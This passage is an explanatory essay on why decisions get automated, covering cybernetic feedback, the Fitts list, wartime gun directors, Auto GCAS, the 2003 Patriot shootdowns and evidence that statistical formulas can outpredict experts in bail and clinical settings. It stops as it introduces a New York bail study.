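# Speed and precision as reasons to automate decisions, and how automation displaces human judgement

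## What it means to automate a decision, and what attracts people to it

Decision automation means letting a machine choose what happens in a particular case, such as whether an applicant gets a loan, which aircraft lands first, or when a shop reorders stock. It differs from the older practice of having a machine carry out a person's choice. Since the 1940s, its advocates have given much the same reasons: machines act faster than people, repeat a procedure more exactly, and do not tire.

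Norbert Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), gave a name to people who feel the pull of these reasons too strongly. The "gadget worshiper" is a type of engineer, or organiser of engineers, who admires the machine for its freedom from the human limitations of speed and accuracy. Wiener gives this motive half a sentence and does not dispute it. He spends longer on the temperament that goes with it. Such a man is impatient with other people because they are undependable and unpredictable. He picks meek subordinates who work hard and start little on their own, and when he learns that a machine can take over some of their functions he is delighted, since here at last is a subordinate that is swift, dependable and never talks back. Wiener knew the type best from American business but thought that it existed under communism too. (He also suspected a further motive, the wish to escape responsibility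 for a dangerous decision, and admitted that this one was harder to establish.)

One attraction of automating a decision is speed and accuracy, which people can often check by timing the machine and counting its errors. Another is having a subordinate who never objects, and no measurement can settle whether that is good. The two are easy to confuse because the same machine offers both.

### Control by feedback

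Wiener (1894–1964), an American mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had helped to build the theory behind the gadgets before he wrote about gadget worshipers. In 1948 he gave the name cybernetics, from the Greek for "steersman", to the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He joined control to communication because an order is a message, and it controls the recipient only if a message comes back showing that the recipient has understood and obeyed. It makes little difference to the person in command whether the recipient is a human being or a machine.

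Feedback is the use of information about the result of one action to correct the next. A household thermostat is the usual example. The owner sets it to 20 degrees. If the room is at 17, the thermostat switches the boiler on, then switches it off when the room reaches 20. If somebody opens a window and the temperature drops, the cycle starts again without further instruction. Wiener contrasted this with the little figures that dance on top of a music box, which follow a preset pattern whatever happens in the room.

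Wiener also showed in *Cybernetics* (1948) why feedback makes a machine precise. Suppose a motor multiplies its input signal by A, and a return line subtracts a fraction λ of the motor's output from the original command X. The signal entering the motor is then Y = X − λAY, and the output is AX/(1 + λA). If, for example, A is 100 and λ is 0.1, the output is about 9.1 times the command. If a heavy load cuts A to 50, the output falls to about 8.3 times the command, a loss of about 8 per cent, whereas a motor without feedback would lose half its output. But in many systems too much feedback makes each correction overshoot, and the machine swings back and forth more and more widely.

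A feedback loop holds its output near a fixed multiple of the command it is given, but it does not change the command. A thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps an empty house at that temperature as steadily as a full one, so somebody outside the loop has to notice that the family has gone on holiday and change the setting.

### A loan application

In *Cybernation*, Donald Michael (1962) distinguished devices that sensed and moved, usually called "automation", from devices that performed logical and decision-making tasks, called "computers". He coined "cybernation" to cover both because they had already merged in places such as oil refineries. In one of his examples, a robot arm at a clock factory oiled eight bearings in a second. The arm took over an action, since someone had already decided that every clock needed oil and where to apply it. By contrast, a computer that printed new stock orders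 based on the rate of sales took over a decision.

The same difference applies to bank loans. When an officer reads the file and approves the loan, and a computer transfers the money and prints the letter, the bank has automated an action. It automates the decision if the computer gives points for income, existing debts and past payments, adds them up, and approves everyone above a certain total, even if the letter still carries an officer's name.

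The scoring computer calculates, meaning that it applies a procedure fixed in advance to recorded inputs. Judgement means deciding a case by weighing considerations that no rule fixed in advance, including whether the usual aim applies at all. Suppose an applicant missed three payments, all during a long stay in hospital, and the form has no box for illness. An officer who learns of the illness has to work out how much it should count. Or suppose the bank's own mistake caused the arrears. Then the officer has to set aside, at least for a while, how risky the borrower is and consider what the bank owes him.

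A clerk who adds up points from a printed table and follows the total is only calculating, so a bank that replaces him with a computer displaces no judgement. Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, expected machines to take over all labour that performs "judgments of a low level", in offices as well as factories. He made exceptions for trades like the corner grocery that were too small to repay the cost of the machinery, or so varied that nearly every job would need new instructions.

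Before a machine can select anything, it needs a criterion, a measurable standard by which its output counts as good. In the method that Wiener described for draughts and chess, the designer assigns credit for captured pieces, mobility and squares commanded. The machine combines these into a "figure of merit" for each legal move and plays the move with the largest figure. Wiener conceded that the combining may be somewhat arbitrary and that the resulting move is often not the best one, but the method lets the machine choose a move without a player's sense of the position. Machines that learn also need a criterion, because Wiener defined learning as a system's adjusting its own procedure to perform better by a given criterion. In draughts the criterion is winning under the rules, which nobody disputes. In lending it might be repayment within a year, profit over ten, or the number of sound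 small businesses in the town, and training a computer to do better by one of these does not show whether it was the right one to choose.

Wiener wrote of accuracy and Michael of precision, and lending shows why the two should be distinguished. Precision is how little the result varies when the same case is assessed again. A scoring computer will give one loan file the same score ten times, while ten officers, or one officer on ten different mornings, will probably give varying answers. Accuracy is how close a result is to the correct value. If the computer puts the risk of default at 5 per cent for a class of borrowers of whom 15 per cent later default, its estimate is ten percentage points too low, and with perfect precision it will repeat that error every time. When officers disagree, the bank can at least see that something may be wrong, but it can't see that from ten identical scores.

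### What is left for the person to do

Once a machine can produce an answer, the bank has to decide what role the loan officer will have. She may decide each case herself and treat the machine's score as one piece of advice. She may instead approve loans that the machine recommends, with no money paid out until she agrees. Engineers call this arrangement a human in the loop. If the machine makes loans on its own while she supervises and can step in to stop a payment, she is a human on the loop. Or she may not be involved at all, in which case the bank can still restrict the machine with pre-authorised limits, which an accountable person sets beforehand, such as a maximum sum for any loan that no employee has seen.

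Requiring an officer's approval is different from giving her the power to stop the machine. If the machine needs her approval, nothing leaves the bank while she is at lunch, whereas if she can only stop it, everything still goes out.

A loan officer may have less influence than her formal role suggests. If she approves four hundred proposals a day and never changes one, she affects lending less than an absent colleague who wrote the limits. Judgement is displaced when a person is still formally responsible for a decision but no longer affects it.

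### The Fitts list

Psychologists were working out the roles of people and machines before computers were common. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, advised the American board that was planning the future of air-traffic control. Paul Fitts of Ohio State University edited the work of ten psychologists. They considered four systems: fully automatic control, automatic control with a human monitor, semi-automatic control with people performing certain critical functions, and control by people with better displays and computers. To choose among these, they asked what people and machines each do better, and their answer became known as the Fitts list.

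| People surpass the machines of 1951 in | The machines of 1951 surpass people in |
|---|---|
| detecting very faint light or sound | responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| perceiving patterns | performing repetitive, routine tasks |
| improvising and using flexible procedures | storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| storing much information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | reasoning deductively, including computation |
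| reasoning inductively | doing many different things at once |
| exercising judgement | |

Some entries in the right-hand column were based on measurements. A person needs more than a tenth of a second to begin moving a control after a signal, even in ideal conditions. In one flight experiment, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots, then uncovered their eyes and told them to level the aircraft. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin when they had only instruments, and 1.35 seconds when they could see the ground. An automatic pilot would respond much sooner. The entry on judgement had weaker evidence behind it, and Fitts and colleagues called the ability "nebulous". They had in mind an experienced controller who faces an unfamiliar emergency and draws on similar ones from the past.

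They wrote that people who can judge are necessary to the degree that "we fail to reduce all operations to logical, pre-set procedures". On this view, judgement is whatever engineers have not yet automated, and it shrinks with every new procedure. They knew this might happen, and qualified their comparison of people and machines by saying that nobody could foresee what machines people would build. Several entries on their list have since moved from people to machines. Machines can now recognise faces and draw general rules from masses of examples, so a designer who still applies the list line by line will hand over much more than a designer in 1951 would have.

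The list by Fitts and colleagues compares the abilities of people and machines one at a time, but a decision usually requires several. Lending takes arithmetic and also the ability to notice an applicant who does not fit the form. A machine's superior arithmetic is an excellent reason to give it the arithmetic, but not obviously a reason to give it the whole decision. Fitts and colleagues did not treat superior speed as settling who should be in charge, and they warned against assuming that a person could successfully watch over a complex automatic machine and take over when it broke down. They acknowledged that any real division of work would balance safety and efficiency against cost, but they declined to discuss the cost.

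### Michael's five advantages

Michael, a social scientist writing for the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions in California, discussed the attractions of automation first. He began with the case for the machines, though his main purpose was to warn of unemployment and of citizens unable to understand the world that computers would run. Cybernated systems, he wrote, work with "a precision and a rapidity" unmatched in humans. He offered no measurements for this, but few readers would have wanted them for most of the tasks he had in mind. He then listed five advantages that drew managers and governments to such systems.

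A firm that cybernates successfully often has lower costs than a rival that employs people. An official of an electrical company, whom Michael quotes from a news magazine, thought the only open questions were how far and how fast to go, because competitors would do it anyway. Michael supposed that nations probably faced the same pressure from one another. A smaller staff also gives management fewer human-relations problems, among which he counted over-long coffee breaks, union negotiations, errors and indifference. Computers give managers current information and forecasts of a decision's likely results, while feedback deals with routine troubles. He cites an automatic lathe that gauges each part, resets its own tools as they wear, and runs for five to eight hours almost unattended. A company can also put its plants near materials, markets or cheaper labour and control them all from elsewhere.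 Finally, the population of the United States was expected to grow by some 80 million within twenty years but its labour force by only 20 per cent, so machines would have to supply much of the extra output.

Of these, only the gain in information is directly about deciding better. Michael's argument for it is good. A clothing chain that knows by Wednesday afternoon which styles have stopped selling can better choose what to do about them, and a manager with fewer small distractions has more time to think. Fewer human errors would help too, though Michael lists errors alongside coffee breaks and does not ask what errors the machines would make instead. Control at a distance lets head office make more of the decisions but does not improve them. Cost, competition and output would all give a bank reason to automate its lending even if the computer chose borrowers no better than the officers did,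 or slightly worse but much more cheaply.

I do not think this discredits the commercial reasons, because a cheaper decision that is just as good benefits borrowers as well as the bank.

The commercial reasons are still reasons to buy a machine, but they are weak evidence that the machine decides well. Michael himself expected "disastrous mistakes" from poor programming and misread output, especially in the early years, when he thought planning by machine would be a fad and few organisations would have the brainpower to do it intelligently.

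Automating to save on human relations has the same appeal as Wiener's obedient subordinate. The ideal servant in *God and Golem, Inc.* never reproves his master, "even to the extent of a questioning glance". An employee who takes long breaks and argues may also point out that an applicant has been in hospital. A bank that automates to have fewer people to manage loses such objections too, and its figures for speed and cost will not show that loss.

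In 1950 Wiener complained that his countrymen had plenty of "know-how" but very little "know-what", the ability to settle what their purposes should be. He granted that machine-made decisions had superior dexterity, but he expected his countrymen to accept them without asking much about the principles behind them. A bank may have every reason to let a computer add up the score, and fairly good reasons to let it pick most of the borrowers. This raises the question of when a sound reason to use a machine becomes a reason to stop judging.

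## Decisions that must be made faster than a person can make them

Some decisions are over before a person could make them, and for these the argument for using a machine is also an argument for not asking anybody at the time. A simple inequality expresses it. The time budget, T, is the time between the first usable signal and the moment after which no action can change the outcome. A person can decide only if

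t(notice) + t(understand) + t(choose) + t(act) ≤ T

where t(act) includes the time that the equipment needs to carry out the choice. Suppose a flood gate takes four minutes to close, and the water arrives five minutes after an upstream gauge first shows a rise. The gatekeeper has one minute to see the reading, work out what it means and make up his mind. A faster gate would give him longer to think.

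The times on the left vary from person to person and from day to day. Fitts and colleagues reported average reaction times for pilots, and if a designer plans for the average pilot, many others will react too late.

When the sum is larger than T, nobody can judge the case as it happens. People may still be able to decide beforehand what the machine should do, and the machine may still choose badly. People now make the speed argument about nuclear launches, share trading and AI-assisted targeting, but it is easier to examine in Second World War anti-aircraft gunnery, where most of the quantities are known.

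### Aiming ahead of the aircraft

Wiener wrote in *Cybernetics* that the speed of aircraft had made the older methods of directing gunfire obsolete even before the war. An aeroplane flew at an appreciable fraction of the shell's speed, so the gunner had to fire at where the two would meet. A shell could take up to 20 seconds to get there, according to *The Ontology of the Enemy*, an interview with the historian of science Peter Galison (Najafi and Galison, 2003). A bomber flying at 300 miles an hour travels about one and two-thirds miles in that time, so the gunner had to aim that far ahead of it.

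Mindell (1996), in *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, a history of control engineering up to 1945, notes that an anti-aircraft shell was worthless unless it burst within about ten metres of its target. To come that close after a 20-second flight, gunners had to know the bomber's speed to within half a metre a second, or roughly one mile an hour, even if they got everything else right.

The shell's flight time also depends on where the aircraft will be, which in turn depends on the flight time. Suppose a bomber is 6,000 metres away and flying directly away from the gun at 134 metres a second (300 miles an hour), and the shell averages 500 metres a second. The first estimate of the flight time is 12 seconds, but by then the bomber will be 7,608 metres away, and the shell takes 15.2 seconds to go that far. Repeating the calculation with 15.2 seconds gives 16.1, then 16.3, and the answer settles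 at 16.4 seconds and about 8,200 metres. A person could work this out with a slide rule, but the bomber would keep moving in the meantime, so the answer would be out of date.

Armies therefore used computing machines called directors. Mindell describes how the crew followed the target through telescopes while the director took in its bearing, elevation and range. The director predicted the target's position by multiplying its velocity by the shell's flight time and adding the result to its present position. The flight time depended on the predicted position, so the director repeated the calculation until the two agreed. It then sent the guns a bearing, an elevation and a fuze setting. The director only calculated, so it took no judgement away from anyone. Even the most automatic system of the war left people to select the target.

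The director's weak point was its estimate of velocity, which it calculated by comparing successive positions. If a telescope operator's shaking hand shifted the apparent position by five metres in half a second, the estimated speed would be wrong by ten metres a second, and the shell would miss by 200 metres. Averaging over a longer period removed the effect of the shaking, but the guns were then aimed using out-of-date information. The need for speed, which was a reason to use the machine, therefore also limited its accuracy.

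### Wiener and Bigelow's predictor

These directors assumed that the aircraft would fly straight. Wiener thought there was good reason to assume this, since a pilot who keeps turning takes longer over his mission and spends longer in danger. But the pilot would probably begin to dodge once the first shell had burst. Even a mild turn, with a sideways acceleration of one-tenth of gravity, moves an aircraft about 196 metres off its straight course in 20 seconds.

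Wiener thought an aircraft's past movements might help predict its future ones, because a pilot under fire cannot manoeuvre freely. Too sharp a turn makes him black out and may break up the aircraft, his controls take time to alter its path, and he will probably fall back on what he practised in training. If a pilot could dodge as cunningly as a good poker player bluffs, Wiener thought there would be little hope of hitting him except with a very wasteful barrage. Wiener later described this work as his second wartime attempt at a machine that would "usurp a specifically human function", in this case forecasting.

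The American committee for wartime research gave Wiener a contract in December 1940, and he hired Julian Bigelow, an electrical engineer. Mindell reconstructs what happened from the committee's files. Their first network followed smooth curves well but oscillated violently whenever the curve had a corner. Wiener decided the difficulty was fundamental and turned to statistics. The new network measured how an aircraft's position at one moment correlated with its later positions, used the correlations to predict the next position, and kept correcting itself as the real positions came in.

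In July 1942 the two men showed it to members of the committee. George Stibitz of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who operated it, said it felt like having his mind read. Warren Weaver, who supervised the work, wondered whether it was "a useful miracle or a useless miracle".

The predictor was of no practical use in the war. According to Najafi and Galison, it never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead, and the gunners needed ten or twenty. In two seconds, a mild turn of one-tenth of gravity moves an aircraft only two metres off a straight path, so the old straight-line method would have done nearly as well. Data from one pilot also did not help much in predicting another, so the process had to start afresh with each pilot. Mindell points out that the mathematics assumed a very long record of past motion, whereas a battery might track its target for only a few seconds before it had to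 fire.

The criterion was also wrong for gunnery. Wiener's method minimised the average squared error, which is mathematically convenient and sensible in many other fields. Suppose one predictor always misses by 20 metres, while another misses by 5 metres half the time and by 60 metres the other half. The average squared error is 400 for the first and about 1,800 for the second, so the first is better by Wiener's criterion. But with shells that are effective within ten metres, the first never brings down an aircraft, while the second does so with half its shots.

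When the committee compared methods on recorded flights, Wiener's did only slightly better than a far simpler design by Hendrik Bode of Bell Laboratories. Wiener reasonably objected that there were only two flights and that a proper comparison needed ten or a hundred. But Bigelow himself had concluded by November 1942 that the method had no practical use in gunnery at that time, and the project ended in January 1943. It had cost just over 30,000 dollars, so little that Mindell suspects there were other reasons for stopping it. The theory became very influential after the war.

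### The flying bomb

Mindell rejects the claim that Wiener's theory lay behind the successful American directors of 1944, because their designers had finished well before Wiener produced his results. The main one was the M-9, an electrical director from Bell Laboratories. In tests, it performed about as well as the existing mechanical directors, or perhaps slightly worse, but the army had already ordered 200 because it needed them quickly. A later Bell design was about twice as accurate and reached an answer two to three times faster, but the army never adopted it because the M-9 was already in production.

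The M-9 was used with two other inventions, the SCR-584 radar and the proximity fuze. The radar followed a target automatically, which removed the errors of an unsteady hand at the telescope, though radar signals also jittered. The proximity fuze sensed the target by radio and set off the shell close to it. Naval Gazing's *The Proximity Fuze Part 1* explains that ordinary time fuzes could be relied on only to burst within 100 yards of the intended point, a distance much greater than the shell's lethal radius. Howeth (1963), in *The Proximity Fuze*, wrote that the problem of naval gunnery "must be solved instantaneously", which was nearly true for the fuze. A shell moving at 600 metres a second relative to its target crosses a zone 20 metres wide in one-thirtieth of a second, so when to burst had to be decided inside the shell.

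The hardest test came in June 1944, when Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs, small pilotless jet aircraft, at London. It launched 244 on the night of 15 June, and the defences brought down only 33, according to Alexander's *The Worsted Manufacturer, Roderick Hill and 'the most courageous decision'*. In the first weeks the guns destroyed less than a tenth of the bombs they engaged.

This result was strange, because a V-1 flew straight and could not dodge. Air Marshal Roderick Hill, who commanded Britain's air defences, explained it in a despatch published in The London Gazette (1948). The bombs crossed the coast at about 340 miles an hour. They flew too high for the light guns and passed the heavy guns too quickly for the crews to use radar and predictor and then turn the guns by hand. The prediction was easy, but t(act) was too long. Guns with electric motors turned faster but needed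 concrete foundations until army engineers devised a portable platform. Even so, *The Flying Bomb*, a chapter of the British official history, counts only 32 of these guns in place by the middle of July.

The crews also had to check that they were not shooting at their own side. Fighters were chasing the same bombs, and Hill's despatch describes how easily a fighter travelling at six miles a minute could enter the field of fire unnoticed while the gunners concentrated on their target. Gunners fired on fighters, pilots strayed into the gun belt, and the two groups blamed each other. A faster director could not solve this problem, because it calculated an aircraft's future position without identifying whose aircraft it was.

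Hill and his staff solved the problem by deciding most of it in advance, in effect setting pre-authorised limits. In mid-July they moved the guns from the hills south of London to the coast and gave them a strip reaching 10,000 yards out to sea and 5,000 yards inland. Fighters had to stay above 5,000 feet while crossing it. A V-1 at 340 miles an hour passed through the strip in about 90 seconds, but the gunners no longer had to watch for a friendly fighter that might be in pursuit. The commanders had taken several days, with a written appraisal and at least two conferences, to settle a question that each gun crew had previously had a minute or two to answer.

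The guns' success rate rose quickly after the move. Alexander gives the share of engaged bombs that they destroyed in successive weeks as 17, 24, 27, 40, 55, 60 and 74 per cent. A harsher test counts all the bombs that the defences observed. Of these, the guns destroyed 261 of 2,934 (9 per cent) before the move and 1,198 of 3,791 (32 per cent) between the move and early September.

Automation accounts for only part of this. New radars, predictors, powered guns and fuzes arrived within weeks of one another, the crews had more time to train, and shells no longer fell on houses because the guns fired over the sea. By one estimate, the new fuze was seven times as lethal against V-1s as the old one, but its use depended on moving the guns. The V-1 was also about as easy a target for a machine as there could be, since it flew straight and had no pilot who could learn. Still, this is strong evidence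 that automatic tracking and calculation can succeed where people are too slow, provided that somebody has first decided what the guns may shoot at.

### Letting the pilot go first

A machine may also have to act because the person who should be deciding has stopped doing so. A fighter pilot who dives at the ground usually means to and usually has plenty of time to pull up, but he may have fainted under heavy acceleration, lost track of which way is up, or fixed his attention on a target. If he is unconscious, there is no upper limit on t(notice), the time he takes to notice the danger.

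In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. Its computer holds a digital map of the terrain and repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled upright and pulled up at about five times the force of gravity. It compares this escape path with the ground below, plus a margin for error. When the path is about to touch that margin, the computer flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the system.

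Auto GCAS acts at about the point where a pilot who had not already begun to recover could no longer notice the danger, decide what to do and pull up in time. Acting earlier would leave more room for error, but the designers' first priority was that the system do no harm, their second that it stay out of the pilot's way, and their third that it prevent collisions. Pilots have good reasons to fly low and dive steeply, and they would soon switch off a system that kept taking control when they were already handling the situation.

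In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. His F-16 went into a steep dive at over 600 knots while his instructor shouted at him by radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) began to pull the aircraft up at a little under 9,000 feet above sea level, and it levelled out above 4,000 feet as the student regained consciousness. By the early 2020s, published tallies credited Auto GCAS with saving about a dozen F-16s and their pilots.

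It is fairly safe to assume that these pilots would otherwise have crashed, although claims about accidents that did not happen usually deserve suspicion because they rest on a guess. The system triggers so late that each pilot had almost no chance left to recover, though a few of those who were conscious might have pulled up at the last instant. The criterion is also unusually easy to defend, and the system can apply it without information about the mission, because a pilot has hardly any reason to fly into a hillside.

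### An engine failure during take-off

Auto GCAS takes control when the pilot has almost no time left to act. Deciding when a machine should take over is harder if a person could still act but might hesitate, and if the warning may be false. Toshiyuki Inagaki, a Japanese systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba, analysed such a case in work published around 2000.

Before each take-off, the crew of an airliner works out a speed called V1. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot should brake, because there is enough runway left to stop. If it fails at or above V1, he should continue the take-off on the remaining power, because an aircraft that tries to stop may run off the end. Even this simple rule takes time to apply. Suppose V1 is 150 knots, the aircraft is gaining four knots a second, and a warning comes on just before V1. A pilot who spends two seconds confirming it will reach 158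 knots and use nearly 160 more metres of runway, and the brakes will have to absorb about 11 per cent more energy.

Inagaki modelled the decision probabilistically, allowing for unreliable alarms and hesitant pilots, and compared the expected loss when the pilot has the final say with the expected loss when the computer does. He found that the pilot should have authority well below V1, and that the computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. In between, the better choice depends on circumstances such as the alarm's reliability.

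A much simplified example with invented numbers shows why authority shifts between pilot and computer. Assume that one alarm in five is false, that the computer brakes at every alarm below V1, and that the pilot recognises nine out of ten false alarms and never dismisses a real one. At low speed, a needless stop causes a loss of one unit, mostly from delay. The computer's expected loss per alarm is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 units. The pilot's is 0.2 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.02 units, a tenth of the computer's.

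Just below V1 a needless stop is rougher on tyres and brakes. If it counts as a loss of five units, the computer's expected loss rises to 1. The pilot's expected loss from false alarms is still only 0.1, but now he may hesitate and brake too late. If he does so after one alarm in ten, one late stop in ten ends in an overrun, and an overrun counts as a loss of 1,000 units, that adds 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 10 units. His total expected loss is then about ten times the computer's. On these assumptions the computer should have authority once the pilot's chance of braking too late exceeds 0.9 per cent.

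The computer in this example is no better at recognising an engine failure near V1 than at low speed, and it is still worse than the pilot at spotting false alarms. It becomes the better choice near V1 because taking time to check an alarm is now more dangerous than being wrong about it. If a more reliable alarm, or a display that plainly showed "stop" or "go", made hesitation rare enough, the pilot would therefore remain the better choice until later in the takeoff.

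Many aviation specialists held that the human operator must always have final authority, partly because he is responsible for the lives on board and partly because a designer cannot foresee every emergency. Inagaki's result is a serious objection to "always", but it does not show that airlines should install the computer. Airlines still leave the choice to the captain, and deciding whether to change that would require good estimates of how often pilots hesitate, how often alarms mislead, and what happens when two things go wrong together, such as an engine failure and a blocked runway.

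### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In Inagaki's case everyone agrees on the time budget, because V1 and the aircraft's speed are on the instruments. An air-defence crew must estimate its time budget from what it thinks is approaching. The US Army first designed the Patriot missile system to shoot down aircraft and later adapted it for ballistic missiles too. From 60 kilometres away, a ballistic missile might approach at 1,500 metres a second and arrive in 40 seconds, while an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second would take four minutes. It makes sense to let software classify the missile and recommend a launch, or even launch automatically while the crew supervises, but with an aircraft the crew may have time to ask another unit to identify it.

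During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March one destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. Between these incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The F-16's pilot fired a missile at the radar, damaging it without hurting anyone.

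In 2004 the British Ministry of Defence published its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot's software had mistaken the descending aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. Such a missile would have been heading for the battery itself. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire in self-defence, and they fired. The inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad, because they covered many kinds of missile worldwide instead of the particular threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of what else was in the air. Their training had focused more on recognising threats than false alarms.

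A person approved this launch, but the crew relied on the software's classification to judge how long they had. The returning Tornado posed no threat, so there was no real deadline. Because the software labelled it a missile, the crew thought they had about a minute to act, and that time pressure became a reason not to question the label. It is hard to blame them much, because waiting could have killed them if the label had been correct.

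US Central Command's investigation found that the Patriot operators had mistaken the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed the system's performance throughout the war. It found that Patriot had done well against ballistic missiles, the threat that justified its automation. Batteries engaged nine and probably destroyed them all. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,500 for each missile. If the system had misidentified only one sortie in ten thousand as a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones.

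The task force attributed part of the trouble to how crews used the system. The system was largely automatic, and the army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but the crews faced a few missiles and many friendly aircraft. In 1944 Hill had kept fighters out of the guns' airspace so that his gunners could fire quickly, but the Patriot batteries had to tell friendly from hostile objects as they approached, using identification equipment that the task force judged to have performed poorly.

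The task force recommended giving operators more awareness of what the system was doing and more control over each engagement. That would somewhat slow the response to ballistic missiles, which matters if many arrive together. A short delay would probably have saved the Tornado. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the aircraft's flight path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it.

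## When a formula predicts better than an expert

Accuracy may be a reason to replace a judge who sets bail or a psychologist who advises a parole board, because simple calculations often predict people's behavior better than trained experts who have read the whole file and met the person. Speed is not a reason, since both have more time to decide than an anti-aircraft gunner.

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota who also treated patients, gathered the early evidence in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He compared two ways of using information about a person to make a prediction, which Grove and Meehl later defined in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996). The clinical method relies on informal contemplation, sometimes with discussion among colleagues, and the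 mechanical method relies on a formal procedure such as an equation. A psychologist who talks to a patient and concludes that he may be suicidal uses the clinical method. If she looks up his age, diagnosis and past attempts in a table of risks, she uses the mechanical method.

The comparison between formula and expert concerns only how they combine information. A psychologist's impression that a patient feels hopeless can go into the formula as a number, and she may be the only person who can supply it.

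One study Meehl reviewed, by Theodore Sarbin (1943), compared two ways of predicting the first-term grades of 162 students entering the University of Minnesota. A clerk entered each student's school rank and aptitude test score into an equation. Counsellors had both numbers as well as questionnaires, further tests and an interview with the student. Even with this extra information, the counsellors predicted women's grades no better than the equation did, and men's somewhat worse. For women, the equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with the actual grades and the counsellors' 0.69 (1 would be perfect and 0 useless). For men, the figures were 0.45 and 0.35.

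Meehl found between 16 and 20 comparisons of statistical predictions with clinicians', depending on how strict the inclusion criteria were. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as good or better.

### The meta-analysis of 2000

That collection was small and mixed, but its result held up. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies published in English since the 1920s. It included studies in which people and a mechanical procedure had both predicted the same thing about human health or behaviour, such as a diagnosis, success in training or a return to crime. It excluded studies that predicted horse races, the weather or share prices.

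On average, the mechanical predictions were about 10 per cent more accurate than the clinicians'. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, while the clinicians did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The mechanical advantage held across different tasks and kinds of data, whether the judges were experienced or beginners. Clinicians did worse relative to the mechanical predictions when they had interviewed the person.

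A lead of 10 per cent is modest, and in many studies the expert did as well as the formula. Equal accuracy still favours the formula, because it costs almost nothing to use and an expert's time is expensive. A more serious worry is that researchers choose outcomes they can count, and many experiments had clinicians judge from paper files, without the stakes or follow-up of ordinary practice. The results probably overstate the formula's lead in some clinics, though it would take a large bias to reverse a record that favours the formula so heavily.

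### A formula for missed court dates

Suppose a city wants to predict which defendants will miss their court date if a judge releases them before trial. *Psychological AI* describes a method called select-regress-and-round for exactly this problem. The designer selects a few useful cues, fits weights to past cases by regression, and rounds the weights to small whole numbers. With invented figures, the result might be

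score = 2 × (earlier missed court dates, counting at most two) + 1 if the defendant is under 25

and the city's records might give these rates:

| Score | Share who miss court if released |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6% |
| 1 | 12% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 3 | 24% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 5 | 42% |

A formula gives a score of 4 to a 40-year-old defendant who has missed court twice, and a score of 1 to a 22-year-old who has never missed. The judge knows both men's ages and court records, but she releases the older man, who is polite and has brought his sister, and jails the younger one, who mumbles at the floor.

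If a defendant's manners in court don't predict whether they will turn up later, she has swapped a 12 per cent risk of a missed court date for a 35 per cent one. Fifty such swaps a year would lead to 11 or 12 extra missed dates, with the same number of people in jail. The formula uses only cues that she also has, but it predicts better than she does because it gives no weight to the sister.

A formula also applies the same weights every time, and that alone can make it predict better than an expert. Suppose a judge's rule of thumb would correlate 0.5 with what defendants do if she followed it strictly. Because she gets tired or distracted, her actual decisions correlate only 0.8 with the rule. If the departures are pure noise, her decisions correlate 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 with what defendants do, so an equation that imitated her would predict better than she does.

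Rounding the weights often loses little accuracy and can even improve it, because a regression fits the noise in its data along with the real pattern, and the later decimal places are mostly noise.

The formula can predict better than judges and still often be wrong. Of every hundred defendants who score 4, 65 would have turned up for court, so a city that jails all of them because of their score is wrong about most of them.

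Not every formula predicts better than every person. *Psychological AI* points out that COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts have used on more than a million defendants, is no more accurate than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience. The comparison comes from an experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid on predicting who would reoffend. Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got a similar result. They then tested three other sets of cases, and the algorithms predicted more accurately than people in all three.

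The gap between the algorithms and the participants was especially wide when participants no longer got immediate feedback on their answers. The algorithms also predicted better when both sides had a fuller list of risk factors. Judges rarely learn promptly how a released defendant behaved, so their work more closely resembles the conditions in which people predicted worse than the algorithms than those in which they did equally well.

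### Bail in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, tested the argument on real bail decisions. They used some 750,000 New York City cases from between 2008 and 2013 in which a judge had to decide whether to release the defendant before trial. Judges released nearly three-quarters of the defendants, and about 15 per cent of those released failed to appear in court. The researchers trained a machine-learning algorithm on some of the cases and kept others back for testing. The algorithm used a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record to predict whether the defendant would fail to appear.

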